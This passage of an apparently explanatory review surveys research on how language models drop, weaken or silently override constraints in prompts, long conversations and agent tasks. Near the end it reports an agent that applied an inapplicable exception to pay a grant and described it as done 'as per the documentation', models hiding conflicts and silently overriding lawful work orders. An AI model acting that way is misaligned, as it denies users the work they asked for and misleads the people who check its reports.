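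A separate experiment combined up to five instructions with a short writing topic and up to three arithmetic problems. The models followed a ban on commas every time. DeepSeek also included a required postscript every time, while Llama did so 98.6% of the time and o4-mini 77.8%. A postscript is a looser requirement than a fixed closing phrase, but these results suggest that instructions about endings aren't always easily lost. The main test used only six prompts for each kind of instruction, and the evidence that endings are dropped is weaker than the evidence that prohibitions survive.

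### When the answer itself suffers

A model can also follow formatting rules but do worse at the rest of the task. Mittal reports that formatting instructions reduced o4-mini's accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic from 93% to 27%, but the two figures come from different tasks. The 93% is its average on single trivia, multiple-choice and arithmetic questions without a formatting instruction, while the 27% is its accuracy on sets of three arithmetic problems with a formatting instruction.

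Mittal gives no accuracy for the same sets without a formatting instruction, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the instruction caused. When given an instruction and one arithmetic problem, o4-mini scored 85.9%. With five problems it scored 53.7%, twice its score with three. The rise from three problems to five is hard to explain if formatting simply used up the model's capacity to reason.

There is better evidence that simple prohibitions make answers less informative. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 40 questions that call for detailed answers, with and without rules such as "do not use any commas". The models followed most of the rules more than 90% of the time. But in pairwise comparisons, judge models rated the restricted answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive on average than the unrestricted ones, depending on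 the model and the judge.

In one example, a ban on commas caused an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to cut its answer from 685 tokens to 297. Banning the word "the", which has nothing to do with layout, did similar damage, as did some instructions that a company might well give. When the only rule was to leave out openings such as "Certainly!", Qwen 2.5 7B shortened its answers from 448 words to 113 on average.

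Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also checked what the restricted answers left out, since a shorter answer isn't necessarily worse. They had GPT-4o list the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and look for each one in the restricted versions, allowing for paraphrase. About half of the claims were still there. When the rule banned bullet points, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answers were restricted, also found that the restricted answers had lost more in information than in readability.

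The models could usually write a fuller answer under the same rules. When Llama first answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or without "the", it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it followed the rule from the start. Mistral's figure rose from 52% to 91% and Qwen's from 13% to 59%. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in how the models plan their answers, although Qwen also had trouble writing without commas.

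Most of these models are small and all are old by 2026 standards, so the results can't show how that year's leading models would do. Size alone didn't help, since Llama's 70-billion-parameter model lost more than the 8-billion one.

The missing content counts as a silent drop only if the prompt asked for it. Otherwise, the answer can have a per-constraint rate of 100% and still be much less useful. A judge model may not notice the loss either. When a judge scored the small Llama model's answers one at a time, it found an average quality loss of only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when it saw both versions together.

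### Long conversations and agent prompts

In a conversation, the model has to keep following instructions from many messages ago, and some of those instructions change. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 240 conversations of four to eight turns in which a simulated user added, changed and withdrew rules about form. The model followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Part of this decline may come from having more rules to follow, since conversations began with one or two and could later have three.

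The model also kept following rules the user had withdrawn, on 11% of the turns where this could happen. For example, a user might ask for bullet points, later ask for ordinary paragraphs, and still get bullet points. This is also a missed instruction, but it is easy to overlook because the response follows something the user did say.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain these relapses. Varshney and Yadav trained the model to list the current rules before each response. On the kinds of rules used in training, its list was exactly right on 92% of turns, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before (25.8% compared with 11.0%). The training had made it better at obeying rules in general, including those that no longer applied. Preference training, in which the worse response in each pair usually followed a withdrawn rule, then lowered the rate to 4.2%.

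Longer conversations make the problem worse. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,446 constraints from real conversations and used them in 1,400 simulated ones, each with 50 turns. It tested 11 models and counted a turn as successful only if the response met every constraint in force. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| How the user gave the constraints | Average fall, all models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
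|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the 11, met all three constraints less than 60% of the time by the last turn.

The 63% overstates the effect of time, because the model had one constraint to meet at the first turn and three at the last. But adding constraints gradually did reduce accuracy, which was lower after the third was added than in conversations that had started with three. When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its original level and then fell again, often faster than before.

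The judge model in this test, GPT-oss-120B, caught 98.8% of violations in sample answers but wrongly failed 11.5% of the answers that complied, so true accuracy was probably somewhat higher than reported. Its errors would explain the decline only if they became more common in later turns. Accuracy also fell in the random mixture, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns, so the decline can't be explained by old messages no longer fitting into the tested model's input.

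AI agents face long sessions, long lists of rules and difficult tasks at once. Qi and colleagues introduced AgentIF in 2025 to test models on long agent prompts with many constraints. In a 2026 test of tool use called CCTU, which Vasileva cites, no model completed more than 20% of the tasks when it had to meet every constraint. Coding agents usually receive standing instructions in a configuration file, which they are supposed to follow for the whole session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which models followed instructions less reliably as the context grew longer. It also traces a claim that compliance collapses between the fifth and twentieth turns to a blog post, where the curve showing this was only an illustration.

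### When earlier responses set a pattern

A long conversation contains the model's own earlier responses as well as the user's instructions. If the model leaves out the refund term in one notice and the manager doesn't object, that notice becomes an example of how to write the next one. Language models first learn to continue text, so they are good at picking up such patterns.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested how strong a pattern has to be to defeat an instruction. In the simplest version, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". In the next 1 to 50 turns, which the researchers wrote in advance, the assistant answers "EU" instead. The user then asks another question, and the model answers for itself. The researchers also tested other fixed phrases and larger tasks, such as translating into Russian after a series of French translations.

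On the fixed phrases, the 13 models differed widely. Averaged over all conversation lengths, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1%. After three contrary turns, only six models still followed it more than half the time. Scores on general tests of ability didn't predict which models would keep following the instruction.

Models kept following the instruction longer on the larger tasks, complying 43% of the time on average compared with 27% for fixed phrases. Camassa and Shiller ran two more tests on three models to find out why. Sorting each question into "science" or "humanities" requires the model to read the question, but models stopped following the instruction about as easily as they did with fixed phrases. Writing varied facts on an unrelated topic doesn't require reading the question, yet models followed the instruction at least as well as on the larger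 tasks. So a pattern in the earlier responses seems to have the strongest effect when those responses all look alike. That could be a problem for a shop that produces dozens of notices from one template.

The content of the instruction also mattered, at least for some models. On the fixed phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to say something true or consistent with its training, such as "I love being helpful", but 6% of instructions to say the opposite.

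Letting a model reason before answering made it follow the instruction more often, but not always. On the larger tasks, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 57% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it. Hermes-4 70B improved from 2% to 68% on the fixed phrases, but it sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

It isn't always obvious that the model is wrong to follow the pattern in these conversations. A person who had answered "EU" 50 times without the user objecting might reasonably conclude that the user no longer cared about the original instruction. The conversations are also artificial, since real ones rarely contain an unbroken run of identical mistakes, but a much weaker signal may still affect what a model does. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gave models a rule that redefined a word, followed by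 a single sentence that used the word, and found that the models' behaviour depended on how the sentence related to the rule.

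## How wording and layout change compliance

A shop can't make a model better at counting, but it can decide how to word a length limit and where to put it in the prompt. More precise wording may change what the model writes. Even when it doesn't, it changes whether anyone can show that the model missed something.

The 109-word lamp notice had two silent drops under the original prompt, but it would probably have passed if the shop had asked only for a short, professional-sounding notice that mentioned the refund policy. Most people would call it short, and it does offer a full refund.

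### Three vague constraints made precise

| Vague wording | Precise wording | What the shop gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it short." | "Write no more than 100 words." | A program can count the words. | A good notice of 101 words fails, and the model may cut something useful to stay under the limit. |
| "Sound professional." | "Use no slang, emoji or exclamation marks, and address customers as 'you'." | Two people checking the notice will mostly agree, and a program can check part of it. | One constraint has become four, and a notice can meet all four and still sound cold or careless. |
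| "Mention the refund policy." | "State that customers have 60 days to claim a full refund." | A missing or wrong term is plainly a miss. | The shop has to look up the term and keep the prompt up to date, and the check still depends on meaning. |

The second rewrite is the riskiest because it replaces the professional tone the shop wanted with some outward signs of that tone. If the manager checks only for those signs, a notice that has them but sounds unprofessional will pass.

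The rewrites also turn three constraints into six. If the model meets each constraint 95% of the time, its chance of meeting them all falls from 86% to 74%. A shop that switched to the precise prompt might therefore record more misses than before, even if its notices had improved, because it could now detect misses it had overlooked.

### Requirements the prompt leaves out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares how often models meet the same requirement when the prompt states it and when it doesn't. The paper calls a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the selection rotated between prompts.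 Programs and judge models checked whether the outputs met the requirements, and the judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models guessed formatting requirements most often, in 70.7% of cases. They guessed requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather, in 22.9% of cases.

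A model may guess an unstated requirement correctly now but miss it in a later version. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. Missing an unstated requirement isn't a silent drop, because the requirement was never in the prompt. But the result looks the same to the shop, and it is even harder to catch because there is no written instruction to check the notice against.

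Stating every requirement in one prompt can reduce compliance. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 stated together, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the losses came from conflicts between requirements. For example, making a product description easy to skim can clash with other formatting rules. Other losses had no obvious cause, such as the drop of 81.3 percentage points in GPT-4o's rate for using analogies and examples.

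Yang and colleagues then tried leaving requirements out on purpose. They used a program to search for which requirements to state so that Llama would meet as many as possible, including the unstated ones. The resulting prompts were roughly half as long and raised the average compliance rate by 3.8 points. Most of that gain came from product descriptions, where the rate rose from 83.5% to 92.2%, while the rate for travel advice barely changed.

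A second method revised how the prompt stated its requirements, using feedback on which ones the model had missed, and gained 5.8 points. The revised prompts put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped a few. General-purpose tools for improving prompts, which had no such feedback, gave inconsistent results.

A developer can leave out an instruction that the model follows by default, as long as someone still checks the output for it. If the shop finds that its model always writes in paragraphs, it can delete that line from the prompt, but it should keep the line on its checklist because the next version of the model may use bullet points.

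### Precise instructions that models still miss

A precisely worded constraint can still be hard to follow. Kutomanov cites results in which GPT-4o always followed instructions to include a title, use quotation marks or avoid commas, but met an exact character count only 62% of the time. All four instructions are equally clear, so wording the character-count instruction more clearly would hardly help.

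A precise rule that models follow easily on its own can also become very hard to follow when other rules are added. Kutomanov gives an example from the programming tasks of Harada and colleagues, where one style rule limits each line of code to 79 characters. When it was the only rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. When the prompt contained five other style rules, those rates fell to 2% and 20%.

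Small changes to a number can also affect compliance. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 48 IFEval prompts with a length constraint and varied the word count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around" with each number. They tested one small model, Qwen3 8B, on the resulting 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many responses fail. The model was most erratic with "around", perhaps because a response can then be either too long or too short.

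Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, varied the amount of text around a fixed constraint. Nine models had to explain a concept such as photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, given prompts of about two to about 135 words. Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 10 on how close it came to the required length. The average was 8.12 for the shortest prompts, 6.54 for those of about 27 words and 8.03 for the longest. Baxi concludes that medium-length prompts are the most dangerous.

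There are good reasons to doubt this result. A two-word prompt can't include a 35-word limit, although the procedure for shortening the prompts was supposed to preserve it. The methods section and the graphs list different models. The scores also conflict, since a follow-up experiment at the 27-word length starts from averages of 0.08 to 0.29 out of 1, far below 6.54 out of 10. Judges were unnecessary because a program could have counted the words.

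In a follow-up, Baxi edited the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, given to the model before the user's message) to remove phrases that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" answers. If the reported scores are right, the averages rose to 0.95 or more for all nine models. Baxi attributes the earlier failures to training that rewards helpfulness, but the experiment changed only the prompt. A simpler explanation is that a request for a comprehensive answer conflicts with a 35-word limit. The lamp shop would create the same conflict by asking for "full details" in a 100-word notice.

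### The same request in other words

People phrase the same request differently, so a model that follows an instruction in one wording should also follow it in another. Dong and colleagues tested this by writing nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reworded the prompt, three added a compatible constraint, and three changed the task or a detail such as the number of words. Programs checked only the original type of constraint, so a response could ignore the added one without penalty.

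Their main score is strict. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes every version of it:

reliable@*k* = share of prompts for which all *k* versions pass

The table gives the results for the best model, the best open model and the one whose score fell most.

| Versions the model had to pass | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original only | 95.9% | 92.1% | 58.0% |
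| The original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 88.9% | 41.4% |
| The original and three with an added constraint | 86.5% | 80.0% | 33.3% |
| The original and three with a changed detail or task | 88.7% | 80.6% | 34.2% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 71.0% | 22.2% |

Rewording doesn't account for all of GPT-5's 17.5-point fall from 95.9% to 78.4%. The last row covers all three kinds of change, and requiring ten passes instead of one can only lower the score. Rewording alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points over three attempts and Llama's by only 3.2. Adding a constraint lowered scores more, even though nobody checked whether the model had followed the added constraint. That fits the results on longer lists, where each new constraint made the model slightly less likely to follow the others.

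GPT-5's failures were also concentrated in certain prompts. If it had independently passed each version 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten versions for only 66% of prompts. Rewording an easy request rarely changes whether the model complies, but with a harder one, even swapping in a synonym may change the result.

A language model wrote the variants, so some of them may have changed the meaning. Dong and colleagues had a second model check each variant against the verifier's code. In a trial, the second model caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed prompts.

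Changing a symbol has much larger effects in older and smaller models. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and told them to respond with only the label of the correct option. With the same options, average scores were 63.1% when the labels were numbers, 42.2% when they were letters and 32.6% when they were Roman numerals.

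An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so the score mixes knowledge with compliance. The questions didn't change, so knowledge can't explain the differences between labels. Microsoft's Phi-3 14B scored 63.6% with number labels and 0% with either of the other two kinds, while Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored about 79% with all three. Lim and Lim had compressed the models to fit on one graphics card, which may have made them less reliable.

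When they removed the instruction and left only the question and the options, scores fell by 10.8 points with Roman numerals but by 1.9 with numbers. An explicit instruction helped most where the models were least likely to do the right thing without one, much as Yang and colleagues found with unstated requirements.

### Order within a list

Models use some parts of a long input better than others. Kutomanov cites a test by Liu and colleagues in which models answered questions using a set of documents. The models were most accurate when the relevant document came first or last. GPT-3.5 did worse with that document in the middle than with no documents.

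Constraints in a list might be affected in the same way, but the results disagree. Li and colleagues, whose work Kutomanov also describes, asked models to write texts containing between 3 and 20 required words and shuffled the order of the words. Position mattered for every model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 included early words more often, while the smaller Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B included late words more often.

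In the IFScale test, Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared the share of words that models missed in the last third of the list with the share they missed in the first third. With short lists, the two shares were about equal. As the lists grew, models missed a noticeably larger share of the late words, and the gap was largest at 150 to 200 words. With the longest lists, the misses were again spread evenly.

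Vasileva found that position had almost no effect in her shuffled lists of up to 12 constraints. The absolute correlation between a constraint's position and its success averaged 0.029. This agrees with IFScale, where position mattered only in much longer lists. It is harder to reconcile with Li's results, which include lists as short as hers. Li's models were several generations older, and some may have had position biases that later training removed.

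Zeng and colleagues studied the order of difficulty rather than position. According to Kutomanov, they rearranged the constraints in a prompt and found that models of different sizes and designs did better the closer the order was to hardest-first. They linked this to how a model distributes its attention among the constraints. Vasileva's result doesn't refute theirs, because a random shuffle almost never sorts a list by difficulty. Eight constraints have 40,320 orders, and only one runs exactly from hardest to easiest.

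The order probably makes little difference for the lamp prompt. The shop could still put the word limit first and the forbidden word last without any downside.

### Repeating constraints at the end

The evidence for repeating constraints is stronger in long conversations. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which a user asks about images over up to 20 turns and adds rules about the form of the answers along the way, with up to six rules applying at once. On average, the share of rules that models followed rose 22.3 points when all the rules were repeated at the end of the input. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding rules scattered across the conversation. The gain may not carry over to a short prompt that already lists its constraints together.

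Mittal reports that a reminder also works within a single prompt. The revised prompt introduced the constraint under a heading that called it an important formatting instruction, and ended with the sentence "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." In the tests with an added task, models followed the formatting instruction in 69–88% of responses with the original prompt and 90–100% with the revised one. For o4-mini with three arithmetic problems, compliance rose from 71.1% to 95.6%.

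But the new prompt also left out the essay. The original had asked for an essay in capital letters and the answer to a separate question, and the new version kept only the capitals instruction and the question. This made the most common failure impossible, because the model could no longer apply the instruction to only one of two parts. Compliance also rose above its level before any task was added, which suggests that the new prompts were easier. Mittal instead takes the rise as a sign that results from ordinary prompts understate what models can do.

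A reminder is easy to add and may well help. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the closing sentence, the heading or the missing essay.

### Format and placement

Developers often write long rule lists in markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings and bullets, because they believe models follow the rules better that way. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) compared markdown with plain text, continuous prose and tables by giving five models between 10 and 160 rules, either in the system prompt or in the user's message.

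No model did reliably better with markdown, and one with 35 billion parameters did better with plain text. At 160 rules, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user message mattered at least as much as their format for four of the five models. But neither placement can be recommended in general, because the one that helped two models hurt two others and made no difference to the fifth.

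Each model answered 960 prompts in this experiment. If the prompts were divided evenly, each combination of format and placement had 120, spread over all the list lengths, so small differences could easily be due to chance. A developer with a long list would do better to test both placements on the model they use than to copy another team's layout.

Format mattered more for reference material. In a second experiment, Eliav asked the models for facts from an invented encyclopedia of 8,780 entries. They recalled almost everything until the input reached about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, accuracy dropped and varied by format. For one model at 128,000 tokens, the best and worst formats were 48 points apart. Most of these failures were easy to see. *Prompt Design at Scale* reports that models near their input limit refused to answer up to 79% to 90% of the time and never made up a fact.

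Moving a rule from the user's message to a separate document has a more consistent effect. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 AI agents the same tasks and rules, with each rule either in the user's message or in a document in the agent's working environment. All 12 broke the rule more often when it was in the document, six of them by 45 to 64 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B broke 1.5% of the rules in messages and 66.0% of those in documents. The other six rarely broke rules in either place, and their rates rose by 0.5 to 5.2 points.

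The researchers think agents treat a rule as more binding when they receive it as an instruction. A company that keeps its refund terms in a policy file and tells the agent only to write a notice is relying on the weaker placement. It could copy the terms that matter into its message to the agent, although each copied rule makes the prompt longer.

### Splitting one prompt into several

If long lists cause misses, a user could divide the list among several calls to the model. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar, assigning different requirements to different parts of a larger system, but they didn't test it. None of the other experiments described here directly compares one multi-constraint prompt with the same constraints spread over several calls.

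The rates Yang and colleagues measured, 98.7% for single requirements and 85.0% for GPT-4o with 19 together, give a rough idea of the most that splitting could achieve. If every requirement had the same chance of being met and failures were independent, a response would meet all 19 about 78% of the time at the first rate and 5% at the second.

That ceiling assumes that no call undoes what another has done. This is plausible when the calls produce separate texts, for example if one writes the lamp notice and another works out the cost of the replacement switches. It is much less plausible when every constraint applies to the same notice, because a second call that shortens the draft to 100 words might remove the 60-day term that the first call included.

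Two-step methods have had some success on a single text. Llama removed the commas from a finished answer, and two of the three models in Vasileva's test did better when they corrected their own work, though not when they planned first. In both cases, the model had the first answer and the relevant instructions during the second step. If the shop's second call contains only the draft and the words "cut this to 100 words", the model won't have the instruction to keep the refund term.

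## What models do when instructions conflict or the model disagrees

Suppose the lamp shop's lawyer adds a seventh requirement, that the notice must reproduce a 130-word safety statement in full. No notice can do that and stay within 100 words. However well the model counts, it has to break one instruction or tell the shop that it can't follow both.

A model could fail to apply the 60-day refund term for a different reason. The term takes only a few words to state and conflicts with nothing else in the prompt, but the model might treat 60 days as too short and silently override it. Neither failure comes from having too many instructions, so a shorter list wouldn't necessarily prevent either.

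### Prompts that no response can satisfy

Vasileva put 444 impossible prompts in her test and required a logical proof that each was impossible. Some proofs are immediate, as when a prompt bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". Others take a step or two. One prompt requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the sentence before it and forbids using any word twice, so any text of two or more sentences breaks one rule or the other. Some pairs of constraints clash only because of their specific values, such as a request for three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. She excluded clashes caused by quirks in her verifiers, since a model has no information about those.

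No response from any of the 15 models passed every constraint in an impossible prompt, which suggests the verifiers work. Vasileva then looked at which constraints the responses did satisfy and reported three rules.

| Rule | What usually survived | What usually lost |
|---|---|---|
| Including something concrete beats avoiding something general | Including given words: 73–100% | Avoiding a letter: 0–7% |
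| A prohibition beats a requirement | Using no digits: 84–91% | Including equations: 4%; including numbers with a set sum: 0% |
| Natural prose beats an imposed structure | Alternating sentence lengths: 56% | Sentence lengths that change in one direction only: 7% |

The first two rules seem to contradict each other, because a ban on a letter is also a prohibition, yet models drop it. The reason is probably that a ban on digits takes less work to obey than a ban on the letter "e". Ordinary prose contains few digits, so a model can avoid them while writing more or less as usual, but it would have to check every word for an "e". If the first rule also applies to the lamp notice, the model will include the lawyer's statement and exceed the word limit.

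The results are less consistent than Vasileva suggests when she calls these rules deterministic. She wrote each contradiction on three topics and tested 15 models, so a rate such as 56% is based on about 45 responses. Models also often satisfied neither constraint. One prompt banned the letter "r" and set a puzzle about putting animals in order, but every animal's name contained an "r". Models solved the puzzle in 33% of responses and obeyed the ban in 7%. Since no response could do both, 60% did neither. Models solved such puzzles 65% of the time when the prompt asked for nothing else, so the contradiction also made them worse at following the instruction they were more likely to keep.

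She suggests that models keep whichever constraint took more planning, much as people hold on to a project because of the work they have already put into it. Her other example is the prompt about linked sentences, where models kept the links 62% of the time but followed the rule against repeating words only 2% of the time. She notes that each of these results rests on three prompts and needs replication. A simpler explanation is that the two constraints models broke more often, avoiding a letter and never repeating a word, apply to every word of the text, so they are the easiest to break by accident.

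Only 55 of the 444 prompts contain two instructions that directly contradict each other. The other 389 contain longer lists of instructions that can't all be satisfied together. Models mostly dropped the same kinds of instructions from these lists as from long lists they could satisfy, with the same ranking from most to least often followed. They obeyed a ban on a word 90% to 100% of the time, but met an exact word count only 2% to 7% of the time.

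These figures don't show whether the models noticed the problem, because Vasileva scored only the text inside the answer tags.

### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

Models can often find conflicting constraints when asked to. *ConInstruct* (2025, presented at AAAI 2026) measures how well they do this. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 84.9% on average, compared with 49.4% for guessing. It did better when the two constraints were of the same kind, such as two different lengths (88.3%), than when they were of different kinds (78.3%). The lawyer's statement and the word limit are of different kinds, and the model has to work out how long the statement is to detect the conflict.

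Larger models generally improved as the number of conflicts in a prompt grew, but the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B still overlooked many of them.

A model that can identify a conflict when asked may still not mention it while doing a task. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee and colleagues measured both whether models could identify a conflict and whether they mentioned it, using prompts that assign two opposing roles of equal standing. They used eight pairs of roles and gave the models no rule for choosing between the roles in a pair. For each pair, they wrote 20 tasks, ten designed to favour each role, and one question asking directly whether both roles could be satisfied together. They presented the roles in three wordings and in both orders, and each model answered every prompt three times.

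The five models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When asked directly, they acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses. During the tasks, only 22% of responses stated it outright, while 36% hinted at some tension and 42% didn't mention it.

The models rarely refused. In 45% of task responses, the model answered from one role and dropped the other. It blended the two roles in 30%, answered from each in turn in 23%, and refused or asked the user to choose in 2%. A judge model placed each response on a five-point scale from one role to the other, and 35% of the 4,348 compromises were closer to one role than the other.

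| First role | Second role | Compromises at the midpoint | Leaning to the first | Leaning to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Cautious | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Quantitative | Plain-speaking | 53% | 2% | 45% |
| Buyer | Seller | 30% | 62% | 7% |
| Affirming | Challenging | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Risk-seeking | Risk-averse | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Conservative | Progressive | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Deontologist | Utilitarian | 46% | 22% | 32% |
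| Introvert | Extravert | 76% | 12% | 12% |

Someone who asked for terms fair to both buyer and seller would therefore often get a text that looked balanced but favoured the buyer. Lee and colleagues also tested the second pair in the table without a judge, by counting digits and statistics. Responses written under both roles had far fewer than those written under the quantitative role alone.

Lee and colleagues call the difference between 72% and 22% a disclosure gap. If the models had failed to detect the conflict, they would have missed it when asked as well. Llama is the clearest case, since it acknowledged the conflict in nearly all the direct checks but rarely while doing a task.

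The gap is real, but 50 percentage points overstates it. In the direct check, the judge counted a response as acknowledging the conflict if it described the roles as either incompatible or "in tension". A task response that mentioned only a tension was counted in the 36%. The fairer comparison is therefore between 72% and 58% (22% plus 36%). Much of the remaining difference is in how plainly the models state the conflict, which still matters because a user can easily miss a hint.

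The prompts may also have discouraged disclosure. Two of the three wordings told the model to respond in the first person as the person described, and the other told it to answer from a "single, combined identity". To point out a contradiction in its role, the model would have had to step out of that role. The direct question, by contrast, itself raised the possibility of a conflict.

The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. Lee and colleagues measured agreement among their five candidate judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.84 on which way a response leaned, 0.72 on whether it stated the conflict and 0.62 on how it resolved the conflict. When a second judge, GLM-5.2, rescored the responses, it found almost the same shares of one-sided and blended answers, but it put 54% of the compromises off the midpoint,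 compared with 35% for the first judge. Lee and colleagues found that the acknowledgment labels were more sensitive to the judge than the resolution labels, so the 22% is also approximate. Even judges that agree could all make a mistake that people would notice.

All five models were small or mid-sized, and each prompt was a single message in English. Larger models might state conflicts more often, but this experiment didn't test any.

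The wording of the two roles strongly affected how the models resolved the conflict. On average, about 28% of responses would have to change category for the results from one wording to match those from another, compared with about 3% for simple paraphrases. Models more often answered from each side in turn when the prompt described the two roles separately, and more often picked a side when it ran the descriptions together without naming the roles.

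Order had little effect on average, but it produced some large shifts in opposite directions. On the scale from −2 (buyer) to +2 (seller), the mean was −0.99 when the buyer's role came first and −0.17 when the seller's did.

### System instructions against user instructions

Instructions from different people can also conflict. The shop's system prompt might set the refund term at 60 days, and an employee might then ask for a notice that says 30. Developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority, and some train their models accordingly.

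*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether models do so. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote 1,080 scenarios from a written guide, and the researchers reviewed every batch. Each scenario has up to five instructions that no single reply can follow together. In one, the instructions come from the system prompt, a configuration file, the user, a tool and a saved note, and each specifies a different capitalization style for a list of field names. Programs scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models.

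When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the same instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. Position hardly mattered in Vasileva's lists of compatible constraints, so order seems to matter much more when a model has to choose between instructions than when it can follow them all.

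Models followed policies in the system prompt less reliably than developers might expect. When a policy at the start of the system prompt conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later instruction most of the time, whereas OpenAI's open gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they acted at all. When Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy as labelled text in a user message instead, every model followed it more often in tasks that involved tools or files, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

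*Control Illusion* tested six models and found that phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced them more than whether an instruction came from the system or the user. Restoring the system prompt's authority by changing a model's internal activity has also proved difficult. *Who is In Charge?* reports an attempt to adjust that activity in a direction meant to strengthen the system prompt's authority. The model instead followed instructions more in general, whether they came from the system or the user, and even adjustments in random directions had some of this effect.

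The replies almost never mentioned the conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched for typical phrases and found that at most 2.92% of replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. Such a search misses unusual wordings, and a reply that is a tool call or a file leaves little room for a remark. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the 22% in *Silent Arbitration*, although both are low.

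An agent may also describe what it did in a way that hides the conflict. In one run from *Unfinished-Bench*, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that had only one signature. An internal document required two, except for payments that a bank had returned. The agent first stopped and reported that a signature was missing. After a second prompt to continue, it noted that the exception didn't cover this case, used it anyway, and reported that it had paid "as per the documentation". When the same rule was in the user's message, the model still hadn't paid after six prompts to continue.

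### When the model prefers something else

A model can also miss an easy instruction that conflicts with nothing else in the prompt, sometimes only out of habit. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that go against what they usually learn in training, such as writing code without comments or answering a question wrongly on purpose. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 76.4% on leaving out comments, but 16.0% on unusual formatting and 14.3% on deliberately wrong answers. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a reasoning model, scored 83.2% on wrong answers and 40.4% on unusual formatting. Wrong answers are easy to produce, so Qwen's low score on them probably reflects a habit of answering correctly more than a lack of ability.

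Some users suspect that models also act on opinions about the instructions themselves. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review of Claude Opus 4.7, that the model is sometimes "not so keen" to follow exact instructions that it considers "kind of dumb". This is an impression rather than a measurement, and the same model came second in Vasileva's test, where many of the rules were sillier than any an employer would set. The impression and the test result are compatible, because a model could follow an arbitrary rule in a puzzle and still resist a business decision that it thinks is unwise.

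To measure this kind of resistance in ordinary office work, AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear work orders from 12 areas of business, for a total of 2,175 runs. The orders included drafting already negotiated payment terms, writing a personnel policy and updating a company's internal software. By his standard, a model should write what the user requested or keep suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. He counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

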